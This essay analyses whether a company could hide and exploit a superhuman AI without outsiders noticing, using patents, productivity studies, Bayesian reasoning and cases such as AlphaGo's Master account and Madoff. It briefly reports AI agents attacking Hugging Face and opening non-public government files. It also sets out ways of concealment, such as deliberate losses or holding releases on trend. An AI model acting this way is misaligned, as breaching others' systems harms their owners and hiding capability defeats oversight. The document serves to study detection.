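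If these papers had come from unknown human authors, bad writing might have protected the secret, because few people would have read far enough to see that the results were important. But the company would also have gained nothing from them. To get credit, it would have to make the papers readable. OpenAI did this with its paper on the Riemann zeta function, which people edited, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A few machine-like phrases left after editing would show only that the author had used some AI, as a large share of other scientists do.

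### When scientists stop publishing

A company could publish nothing instead of disguising its discoveries, but that can also raise suspicion, as it did during the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 Flyorov visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded, and found no response. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb.

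He was right, as American physicists had begun withholding such papers voluntarily in 1940 for fear of helping Germany. Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to argue for a Soviet bomb, and that September the government ordered work on uranium to resume. How much his letter mattered is unclear, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on atomic research since 1941.

Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew the field and because physicists had published so many papers on fission, about a hundred in 1939 alone, that their absence was noticeable. His evidence was still not conclusive, since many American physicists had left their usual research to work on radar, which would also have stopped them from publishing.

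Silence is stronger evidence of a secret when it would be unlikely without one. Suppose Flyorov initially thought there was a 10% chance of an American bomb project. If the probability of silence was 0.9 with a project and 0.1 without one, the silence should have raised his estimate to 50%. Now suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company is hiding a superhuman AI. The probability of silence is again 0.9 if the company has one, but it might well be silent anyway, with a probability of, say, 0.6. Its silence would then raise the observer's estimate to only 14%.

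AI companies already have commercial reasons to say little. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In October 2026 it announced that a model had solved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the Lean proof on 10 November, but the 1,147-page written version remained unpublished and nobody had explained why, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

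Other scientists may also share less. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), warned that researchers may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, a company that stops publishing will stand out even less. The episode also suggests that rivals can act on rumours before a company goes quiet. OpenAI learned only later that the pair had been working on a different set of equations.

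A gap in one subject would still be informative if the company kept publishing in all the neighbouring ones, but to interpret the gap, outsiders would need to know which problems the company had tried. OpenAI has not listed the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, though Sutherland has asked it to. If the model had found a fast way to break a common form of encryption, the company could have left that out of the release, and outsiders would have assumed that the model had failed or had not been given the problem.

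### What a rise in patents would show

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Most patent offices publish applications 18 months after the first filing. In the US, an applicant who does not seek patents abroad can ask the patent office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent, which often takes more than two years.

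Suppose a company normally files 20 patent applications a month, with a standard deviation of 6, and a hidden AI begins adding to them. Outsiders see none of the added applications for 18 months, and then see one more month of filings each month. A rise of δ applications a month reaches a z-score of 3 once (18/δ)² months of these filings have been published.

| Extra applications a month | Extra applications filed before the first appears | Time from first filing to a z-score of 3 |
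|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 31 months |
| 10 | 180 | 22 months |
| 40 | 720 | 19 months |

A large rise in patent applications would therefore be obvious almost as soon as it became public, but by then the company would have had a year and a half to use the inventions. If the AI was improving quickly, the first applications to appear would also describe the work of a much weaker system than the company's current one.

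A rise in patent applications would show only that the company had decided to file more. It might have hired more lawyers or bought another business, or it might be using ordinary AI to draft applications more cheaply. Good patents in many unrelated fields would be stronger evidence of a secret superhuman AI, because few companies have experts in batteries, drugs and superconductors. A careful company could hide that pattern by filing through proxies, as the Omegas did in Tegmark's story.

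A patent has to explain how to make the invention, so competitors can test whether it works, which nobody could do with the hidden strengths of DES. But the applicant doesn't have to explain how anyone thought of the invention, and under US law the way it came about cannot count against its patentability.

US patent law requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court rejected applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses it can be the inventor only if that person conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. A company whose AI did all the conceiving has no valid claim to a patent. To get one anyway, it would have to name an employee as the inventor, and that employee would have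 to sign a false declaration.

The patent office has little means of catching a company that names a human as the inventor of something its AI conceived, but a competitor might. If the company sued a competitor for infringement, the competitor's lawyers could demand laboratory records and question the named inventor under oath. They would have a strong reason to look for a hidden AI, since proving that no human conceived the invention could invalidate the patent. A scientist with 20 patents in five fields would be an obvious person to question. This would happen years after the filing, though, and the company could avoid it by never suing over its patents.

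The company could also keep its inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. A trade secret needs no application or human inventor, and it lasts as long as the company can keep it. But the law does not protect it from a competitor who makes the same discovery independently or works it out by taking the product apart. Secrecy therefore suits a manufacturing process better than a battery that anyone can buy and open. The company has to choose early, because in the US it generally loses the right to patent a secret process once it has sold the resulting products for more than a year. If it keeps its processes secret and patents only what buyers could copy, a count of its patents will miss much of what its AI has invented.

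## Uses that leave little trace outside the firm

A hidden AI could do work that never produces anything for outsiders to buy, read or take apart, such as advising executives or helping researchers build a better AI. A company with a secret manufacturing process, by contrast, still has to sell what the process makes. The argument's second premise, that using the AI changes something outsiders can see, may be false for months or years if the AI does only internal work.

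Even when outsiders can see a result, they need some idea of what would have happened without the AI.

| Use of the hidden AI | What outsiders can see | Whether they have a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Improving products | Sales, releases and test scores | Yes, though a rough one in a fast-growing industry |
| Fighting lawsuits | Verdicts, but rarely the terms of a settlement | A weak one, because every case is different |
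| Negotiating contracts | Some of the deals and a few of their terms | Almost none, because nobody knows what the company would otherwise have paid |
| Hiring | Who joins the company | A weak one, because it takes years to tell whether someone was a good choice |
| Political advice | Laws and decisions that suit the company | Almost none |
| Research on the next AI | Nothing until a model comes out | Only for released models |

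### How much extra work reaches customers

Products are the easiest of these for outsiders to watch, but even there much of the AI's work may never reach customers. Pass-through is the share of an internal productivity gain that reaches outputs outsiders can see. If a company's programmers do 60% more work and its customers get 10% more new software, the pass-through is one-sixth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found roughly this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to work out when each programmer first adopted an AI tool. They matched each one with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, rather than someone from the same year, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

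Programmers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. More new apps were appearing in four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The percentage increase in releases was therefore about a sixth of the increase in commits, and little or none of the gain seems to have reached users.

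Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready. In their model, the AI's output X and human effort H are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, the output of one stage of the work is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose X, H and Y all start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited X would raise it by only 26%. If that 21% gain goes through a second stage of the same kind, it shrinks to 9%.

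The study misses most software that companies write for their own use, where a secretive company would probably use its AI. AI tools also tend to write long-winded code, so some of the extra lines may not represent extra work. And programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, the researchers looked at two tools that don't use AI. Adopters of one showed no lasting gain in commits, and adopters of the other gained 23%, so busy projects probably explain only a small part of the result.

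*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level before the target.

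AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compared AI adopters only with people who had not yet adopted it, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with experience. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were larger.

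The study covers only the company's own code, so it doesn't show how much of the extra output reached customers. If the ratio from the GitHub study applied, 109% more pull requests would mean about 22% more releases, which customers might well attribute to a good year.

Low pass-through makes a hidden AI harder to notice, but it also makes it less valuable. Code waiting for review doesn't yet give the company an advantage to hide. A superhuman AI would probably have higher pass-through than today's tools because it could take over the later stages too. In the formula above, doubling both X and H doubles the output. The company in the second study had begun to hand later stages to AI. Over the period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later had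 to undo did not rise. As AI takes over more of the work, more of the gain should reach customers, where outsiders can see it.

### Better decisions

Advice can be valuable without going through all these stages. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project lists what people inside a company might want from a secret AI. The lawyers would want help beating lawsuits, and the communications staff would want to win arguments with the company's critics. The security team would want to know which employees might be leaking, and finding them would also help keep the AI secret. Everyone with access would already be asking for advice on many subjects, including office politics and actual politics.

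Outsiders would find it hard to detect an AI's good advice from the company's results. Suppose a company fights six major lawsuits a year and usually wins half of them, and the AI raises this to three-quarters. An observer who knew the usual rate would need 36 cases, or six years, for the record to reach a z-score of 3. In practice it would take longer, because many cases settle in private and nobody knows how many of them the company deserved to win.

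Using an AI to negotiate contracts could be worth much more. The first public version of Anthropic's share prospectus left out the total it has agreed to spend on computing power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. The two figures differ partly because they count different things. If an AI negotiated 2% off a bill of $518 billion, it would save about $10 billion. Outsiders couldn't detect a saving of that size from estimates that are $289 billion apart. The suppliers would know what they had agreed to, but they couldn't know what a human negotiator would have accepted.

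Good decisions eventually improve a company's profits, but by then their effects would be mixed with thousands of other influences, and investors already expect some chief executives to have better judgement than others. The gains from this kind of use are limited mainly because a company makes only so many large decisions, and competent people already get many of them right. It could make a rich company richer, but probably wouldn't turn a start-up into a giant within a few months.

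### Spending the whole advantage on the next AI

AI research has no such limit, and it provides the most serious objection to the argument that a company reveals a hidden AI by using it. A company could put everything it gains from the AI into building a better one. It would be fully exploiting the AI, because its technology would improve, but its sales, products and papers could all stay as outsiders expected.

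Suppose a company has been progressing at the same speed as the rest of the industry. It then uses its AI to double its pace for a year, but keeps releasing models that match the public trend. By the end of the year, it has made two years' progress and released one year's worth. It is now a year ahead of the industry, but anyone tracking its releases would have found nothing unusual. The tests described earlier depend on a visible gain accumulating over time, and here the visible gain is zero every month.

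The lead would become visible only when the company released its best model. A year's progress on Epoch AI's index is about 14 points, so a model one year ahead would beat the record by roughly twice the largest jump since the start of 2024. Everyone would notice, but the company would already have its lead.

How large the lead becomes depends on what the AI speeds up. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, told Anthropic's staff in a September 2023 talk (*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*) that better software had driven about half of recent AI progress and more computing power the rest. He thought that an AI able to do all AI research might make software progress ten times faster, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns got in the way. The table assumes that this split still holds and that a hidden AI doesn't get the company any more chips.

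| What speeds up | Overall pace | Lead after a year | Lead on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress doubles | 2 times the public pace | 1 year | 14 points |
| Only software progress doubles | 1.5 times | 6 months | 7 points |
| Software progress becomes ten times faster | 5.5 times | 4.5 years | 63 points |

The table also assumes that the pace stays constant, but a better AI might speed up the research that produces its successor. If the company worked at twice the public pace for six months and four times the pace for the next six, it would make three years' progress in the year and finish two years ahead. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the pace would slow instead. If the company's releases stayed on trend, outsiders couldn't tell from them which was happening.

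In this case, the second premise is false for as long as the company is willing to wait, so the argument supports only a prediction about what happens when it stops waiting. Until then, the company has earned nothing extra from its AI, though it may have a good deal of unused power.

### What outsiders know about AI-led research

AI companies already use their own models for research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked out the figure from Slack messages and other internal records. AI collaborated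 on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

These figures describe who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. So by its own account, the company had not reached the starting speed in the example above.

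Yet two months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If research was less than twice as fast, its gain was less than a seventh of the gain in code, a ratio close to the one from commits to releases on GitHub. The cause seems similar too, since The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

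Even the company finds it hard to measure its own speed. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that its models automating research posed very little risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also pointed out that the company's argument had overlooked that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

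Outsiders have even less evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tried to work out whether help from AI explained the strength of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose existence leaked in March. He concluded that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain it. His calculation would have been a guess without another staff survey, run by Anthropic, in which one of 18 researchers thought an early version of Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

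*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outsiders know Claude's share of the work only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The models the company released that summer would have been the same if it had said nothing.

Outsiders can't easily observe the inputs to a company's research either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models, how much data they used or how long the training took. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to capital. Both could reveal a growing reliance on AI, but only if the company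 shared the results.

### What it costs to wait

People who think using the AI would reveal it reply that research costs money, that holding back a better model means losing sales, and that a company that slows its releases will make people wonder why.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a company that already sells AI can pay for the research with ordinary sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and other infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. It could have moved much of that spending to research led by a hidden AI without any visible change in its accounts.

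Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for research computing at that rate for 11 years. He interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Putting AI's gains back into AI research would therefore surprise nobody, though investors might not expect it to go so well.

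Future bills are much larger. Tom's Hardware puts the average cost of Anthropic's five biggest computing deals at about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At that rate, $131 billion would last 15 months without income from customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its spending. The company can keep its stronger model hidden if models on the public trend earn that much, but otherwise it will be under pressure to release something better. The need for money therefore limits how many years a company can wait, but it doesn't rule out waiting one year.

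The second reply, about lost sales, is stronger when chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. In the first half of 2026 it used $2.38 billion of computing to serve paying customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar of computing. If it had moved $500 million of that computing to secret research, it might have lost about $3.4 billion in sales, a fifth of its revenue. Investors would have noticed that drop, even though the company's growth varies so much. A company that wanted to hide its research would do better to take the computing from its other research projects, which bring in no revenue.

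The company would also forgo the extra customers that a much better model would attract. Competition for them is close. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company a year ahead could easily win those customers, so every month it holds the model back is expensive. This gives the company a reason to end the secret early, but it gives observers no evidence of the secret, because they can't see sales that never happened.

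A slower release schedule would be visible because rivals' frequent releases provide a good baseline. A company that released nothing for six months while its rivals released several models each would attract attention, as physicists did when they stopped publishing on fission. But a delay can have innocent causes. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems. And the company in the worked example shows no delay, because it keeps releasing weaker models on trend.

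### Who would know

If products and accounts reveal nothing, the secret depends on the people inside. Kokotajlo expects only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams in a closed-off part of the company to know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. He points out that AI research done by AI needs fewer humans than earlier secret projects in the technology industry, such as Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, which employees exposed.

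He also expects the company to tell some people in the White House. If it didn't tell the president and an employee spoke out, the president might shut the project down. A president who already knew, and had agreed that the technology had to be kept from China, would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. The government could then help improve security and discredit anyone who talked. This is a prediction about politics, and a president might react quite differently, but it does show that a company could lower the risk of a leak by telling a few more people.

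Anthropic's staff are not in that position. Its internal platform, which runs 30,000 agents, is hardly closed off, and the company publishes figures about it. To do the same work in secret, Anthropic would have to restrict its best model to a small group and explain to everyone else why they were using a weaker one.

Kokotajlo wants companies to promise in advance to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass a certain level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to any model they are still using internally. Anthropic has promised something narrower. According to Ghaffary, it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. Such an evaluator could notice a doubling of research speed that no customer or investor would see. But most employees in Kokotajlo's scenario don't know about the hidden AI, so an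 evaluator with ordinary employee access might miss it too.

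## Whether observers would draw the right conclusion in time

Once a company starts using its hidden AI in its public activities, its results may look strange enough to need explaining. The argument's fourth premise is that observers will find the right explanation, and the fifth is that they will find it early enough to respond. The detection tests described earlier help only to show that the results need explaining. A high z-score makes luck an unlikely cause, but the cause could still be unusually good staff, a popular product, inside information or false accounts.

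### Why the prior matters so much

Bayes' rule shows how far an anomaly should move an observer towards one explanation. It starts from the prior, which is the probability the observer gave that explanation beforehand, expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio measures how many times likelier the anomaly is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Then

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

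Suppose half the companies with a hidden AI show a certain anomaly, compared with 1% of companies without one, so the likelihood ratio is 50. If 100 out of 100,000 companies have a hidden AI, the anomaly appears at 50 of them and at 999 of the others. An observer who concludes from the anomaly that a company has a hidden AI would be right only about 5% of the time. If 5% of the companies have one instead, the anomaly appears at 2,500 companies with a hidden AI and 950 without, and the observer would be right about 72% of the time.

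The same anomaly is easier to attribute to hidden AI when observers already think hidden AI is plausible. In 2015, few people would have put the chance that any company had a secret superhuman AI at even 0.1%. An observer in late 2026 knows that several companies have kept models stronger than the ones they sell, and can reasonably start from a higher probability, at least for those companies.

But the AI that anyone can buy has improved too, so companies without a hidden AI have a new way to produce surprising results. If that cut the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5, a prior of 5% would rise to only 21%. Each anomaly is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden system, even though progress in AI makes observers more likely to suspect one.

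The likelihood ratio also depends on how well observers can rule out everything else. Each explanation predicts something they could look for.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gain disappears from later results | Anyone who keeps watching |
| Talent | The gain moves when certain people change jobs | Competitors who hire them |
| Fraud | Customers, trades or money turn out to be missing | Auditors and regulators |
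| Inside information | The best trades come just before announcements | Exchanges and regulators |
| A good public product | Customers get real benefits from it | Anyone who buys it |
| A hidden AI | Staff can't explain how they did the work, or the company excels in several unrelated fields at once | Employees, or lawyers who question them under oath |

Outsiders can't easily test for the hidden AI directly, so they would mostly have to infer it by ruling out other explanations, which is slow. Suppose an observer who notices an anomaly assigns a probability of 5% to a hidden AI, 5% to luck, 25% to fraud, 25% to a good public product, 20% to inside information and 20% to talent. Ruling out fraud alone raises the probability of a hidden AI to less than 7%. Ruling out every alternative except talent raises it to 20%. Talent is the hardest to rule out because nobody knows how good the best people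 can be, and it is still the usual explanation for the Medallion fund.

### The Go player called Master

Observers have caught a secret AI quickly at least once, in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. On 29 December that year, an account called Magister appeared on Tygem, a Korean Go site, and began beating professionals. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to a Chinese site, FoxGo, on 1 January. By the end of 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none.

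Posters in the forum thread *Who's playing in Tygem?* (2017) were treating Master as a program by 2 January, the fifth day of its run of games. According to a news report the next day, Ali Jabarin, a European Go professional, was certain that an AI was behind the account but unsure whether it was AlphaGo.

Master's wins and speed led observers to conclude that it wasn't human. Yu Bin, head coach of China's national team, noted that Master made a move almost every five seconds and said its victories were too overwhelming for a human, according to China Daily's *Unknown master beats top Go players* (2017). Hua Xueming, the team's leader, added that humans show weakness when their emotions swing and that this player didn't. Master also played about ten games a day, between ten in the morning and ten at night.

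A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. If a human champion would win three-quarters of his games against such opponents, his chance of winning 30 in a row, as Master had by the third day, would be about one in 5,600. Even an observer who had initially put the chance that the account was an AI at only 1%, and who expected an AI to win every game, should by then have been 98% sure it was one. The champion's chance of winning all 60 games would be about one in 31 million.

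Observers took longer to settle who owned the program. Dou (2017) reported in *Is AlphaGo the Master?* on 4 January that almost everyone agreed Master was an AI, but people still disagreed about whether it was AlphaGo. On the forum, pookpooi had listed other programs thought to play at a professional level, including DeepZenGo from Japan and two rumoured to be linked to the technology companies Tencent and Acer. According to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, many observers suspected another team because Chinese and South Korean scientists had said they were working on such a program.

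According to *AlphaGo prevails by beating all human champions* (Kim, 2017), people suspected from Master's style that it was a new version of AlphaGo. But Kotaku Australia, which carried Jabarin's opinion, thought Google was unlikely to be the owner. Google had publicised AlphaGo's earlier matches heavily, so Kotaku doubted it would release a champion-beating AI without even a post. Google also already had accounts reserved on the main Go sites. Kotaku reasoned sensibly from Google's past behaviour but reached the wrong conclusion.

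On the seventh day, DeepMind engineer Aja Huang revealed in a public chatroom that Master was AlphaGo, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, then confirmed it on Twitter, according to The Next Web (2017). Outsiders had worked out within five days what kind of player they faced, and had narrowed its owner down to a handful of suspects by the time DeepMind came forward.

Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, was an outsider who lost to Master three times, and he wrote afterwards that he had known its identity from the beginning. While the games were still going on, he posted that he couldn't sleep for thinking about the strength of computers, but he didn't say whose computer he meant. He kept the secret for a week, which was as long as it needed to be kept.

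Ten months earlier, a similar suspicion had led to a much less certain conclusion. In February 2016, shortly before the Lee match, a Korean news channel reported that a Tygem account named "deepmind" might be AlphaGo. The account was British and had become much stronger since December. According to CutFirstThinkLater, in *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem... and it seems quite strong*, a professional player who also programmed AI analysed the account's games and found the calm judgement typical of a machine. According to the report, one opponent had chosen an unorthodox opening because he suspected a robot, but another forum member pointed out that he always played that opening.

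According to a third member, Huang said he was playing the games himself. Others doubted he was good enough, and nobody in the thread settled the question. The account's recent record of 11 wins and 9 losses proved nothing, so people judged it by its name and their impressions of its style. Experts who expect to see an AI can find signs of one in ordinary play.

DeepMind also made Master easy to catch. Master played in public, against the people best able to judge it, and never lost. If it had deliberately lost one game in four and paused before its moves, observers could not have used the calculation above to distinguish it from a human champion. DeepMind had little reason to disguise the program this way because it wanted to test it.

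Observers would know which company was making strange profits, but they couldn't learn the cause from its accounts. Go players had the opposite problem with Master, because they could see that it was a machine but not who owned it.

### Madoff's impossible returns

Bernard Madoff, a financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones and reports profits that don't exist. Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator, told Congress in February 2009 that he had seen through it in five minutes. Madoff's reported earnings rose in a straight line without a down day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whistleblower says SEC ‘roars like a lion, bites like a flea’* (2009). An honest fund that makes money in two months out of three has about a one-in-2-million chance of going three years without a losing month.

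Markopolos took his suspicions to the SEC in 2000. He said he had given the agency enough warning signs and mathematical proof to shut Madoff down when the fraud was under $7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. The SEC's enforcement officials dismissed his repeated warnings for nine years, according to Time (2009). When Madoff was arrested in December 2008, investors faced potential losses of $50 billion.

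Markopolos both detected that something was wrong with Madoff's results and identified the cause. In a 2005 report to the SEC, he considered two explanations. He thought it unlikely that Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a way of profiting from inside information, and highly likely that he was running a Ponzi scheme. The fourth premise therefore held for Markopolos years before it held for anyone with the power to act.

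The SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency could have uncovered Madoff's scheme at any time from June 1992 onwards if it had followed up the complaints properly. In the inspector general's view, perhaps the worst mistake was that investigators never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party (Hamilton, 2009, *SEC Inspector General Finds Madoff Enforcement Failures*). Markopolos blamed an agency with too many lawyers, too much loyalty to the industry and too many regional turf wars. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the staff who examined his firm. If that is right, a regulator can ignore a correct and detailed warning for years even when none of its staff are corrupt.

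A hidden AI would in most ways be harder to expose than Madoff's fraud, because its profits would be real. One phone call to the right firm would have shown that Madoff's trades had not taken place. The same call about a company with a hidden AI would find nothing wrong, because its trades and its money would be genuine. Anyone who had told the regulator that the profits were too good to be true would look foolish when the auditors confirmed them. A Ponzi scheme also collapses once enough investors ask for their money back, as Madoff's did in the financial crisis. A company with real profits can keep operating and spend some of them on better lawyers.

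Madoff's secret was easier to keep in one respect, because his investors believed they were getting richer and had no reason to complain until the end. A company that used a hidden AI to trade or to win customers would make others lose money or business, and some of them would want to know why. Rivals may be more persistent than a regulator, though they have less power to inspect the company's books.

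### Two delays in 2026

By 2026, AI agents had begun to affect other organisations' systems directly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

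The other delay was much longer, at 12 weeks. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it on 10 September.

These cases differ from the one in the argument because OpenAI was not trying to profit from a secret AI. They are still useful evidence on delay, since the agents left traces that somebody else held. In July the victim noticed within days that something was wrong, but OpenAI was the one that connected its agents to the attack. A company that wanted to keep an AI secret could make the same discovery and say nothing. But OpenAI apparently had to investigate before it knew what its own agents had done, and a company can't plan a cover story for something it doesn't know about.

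Whether 12 weeks is soon enough depends on how fast the AI is improving. If a company works at twice the public pace, a 12-week delay adds 12 weeks to its lead. In the fastest case from the last section, where AI made software progress ten times faster, the same delay would add about a year. An eight-year delay like the one after Markopolos's first warning would make the fifth premise false at almost any speed.

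### What a video app says about a company's AI

Some observers take a company's ordinary business as evidence that its AI is limited. In 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app modelled on TikTok that let people make and share short AI-generated videos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that ChatGPT might soon offer erotica to adults. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company would not bother with such products if it still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy. He concluded that OpenAI had built something impressive and then realised that it was not powerful enough to transform the world by itself.

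Running a video app is some evidence that a company isn't secretly using a superhuman AI, because a company with such an AI would have better uses for the chips, staff and managers' attention that the app takes. The evidence is weaker if such companies would often sell videos or advertisements anyway.

Suppose 60% of AI companies without a superhuman AI would behave as Newport observed. If only 5% of companies with one would, the likelihood ratio is one-twelfth, and the observation lowers a 5% prior probability that a company has one to about 0.4%. If 40% would, it lowers that probability only to 3.4%. The disagreement is mostly about what share of companies with a superhuman AI would behave this way, and there are several reasons to think the share is not very small.

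The most obvious explanation is the need for cash. Even an extraordinary AI runs on chips that somebody has to pay for, and a company can't sell its best model while keeping it secret. This explains advertisements better than it explains Sora. Newport pointed out that Sora's videos were expensive to produce, and that a $20 monthly subscription bought up to 50 of them at low resolution, while TikTok is free.

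A company may also be hedging. Its leaders might think superhuman AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a few years and want a business that survives if it doesn't. OpenAI's investors had put in tens of billions of dollars, and a company that owned popular apps could become an ordinary technology giant if the larger plan failed. Even if the leaders already had the AI, they might doubt they could control it well enough to use it.

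Large companies do many things at once. Most of the people who design a video app don't train the company's strongest model, and if that project were secret, they wouldn't know what the model could do. This argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because both groups need the same chips.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its Sora app, which was unprofitable and used a lot of computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. A senior executive had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers. By Newport's logic, anyone who took Sora's launch as evidence of a weak AI should have taken its closure as evidence of a stronger one. But Axios explained the closure by costs, legal risks and a possible stock-market listing, which would have been good reasons to close the app however strong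 OpenAI's unreleased AI was.

OpenAI was still testing advertisements in ChatGPT that month. Six months later it announced the Navier–Stokes result, which came from a model it had not released. This shows that a company can be working on advertisements and, within half a year, have a private model well ahead of what it sells. It doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything when Newport wrote.

A silly video app is weakest as evidence that a company has no superhuman AI when the company would want to keep one secret. If outsiders believe that nobody with such an AI would run a silly video app, then running one is a good way to hide it. A secretive company with a superhuman AI would be about as likely to run the app as a company without one, or even more likely.

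### When nothing looks unusual

An observer who sees no anomaly can also apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior probability that a company has a hidden AI is 5%. Suppose also that a company exploiting such an AI has an 80% chance of showing an anomaly, while a company that has none or leaves it idle has a 5% chance.

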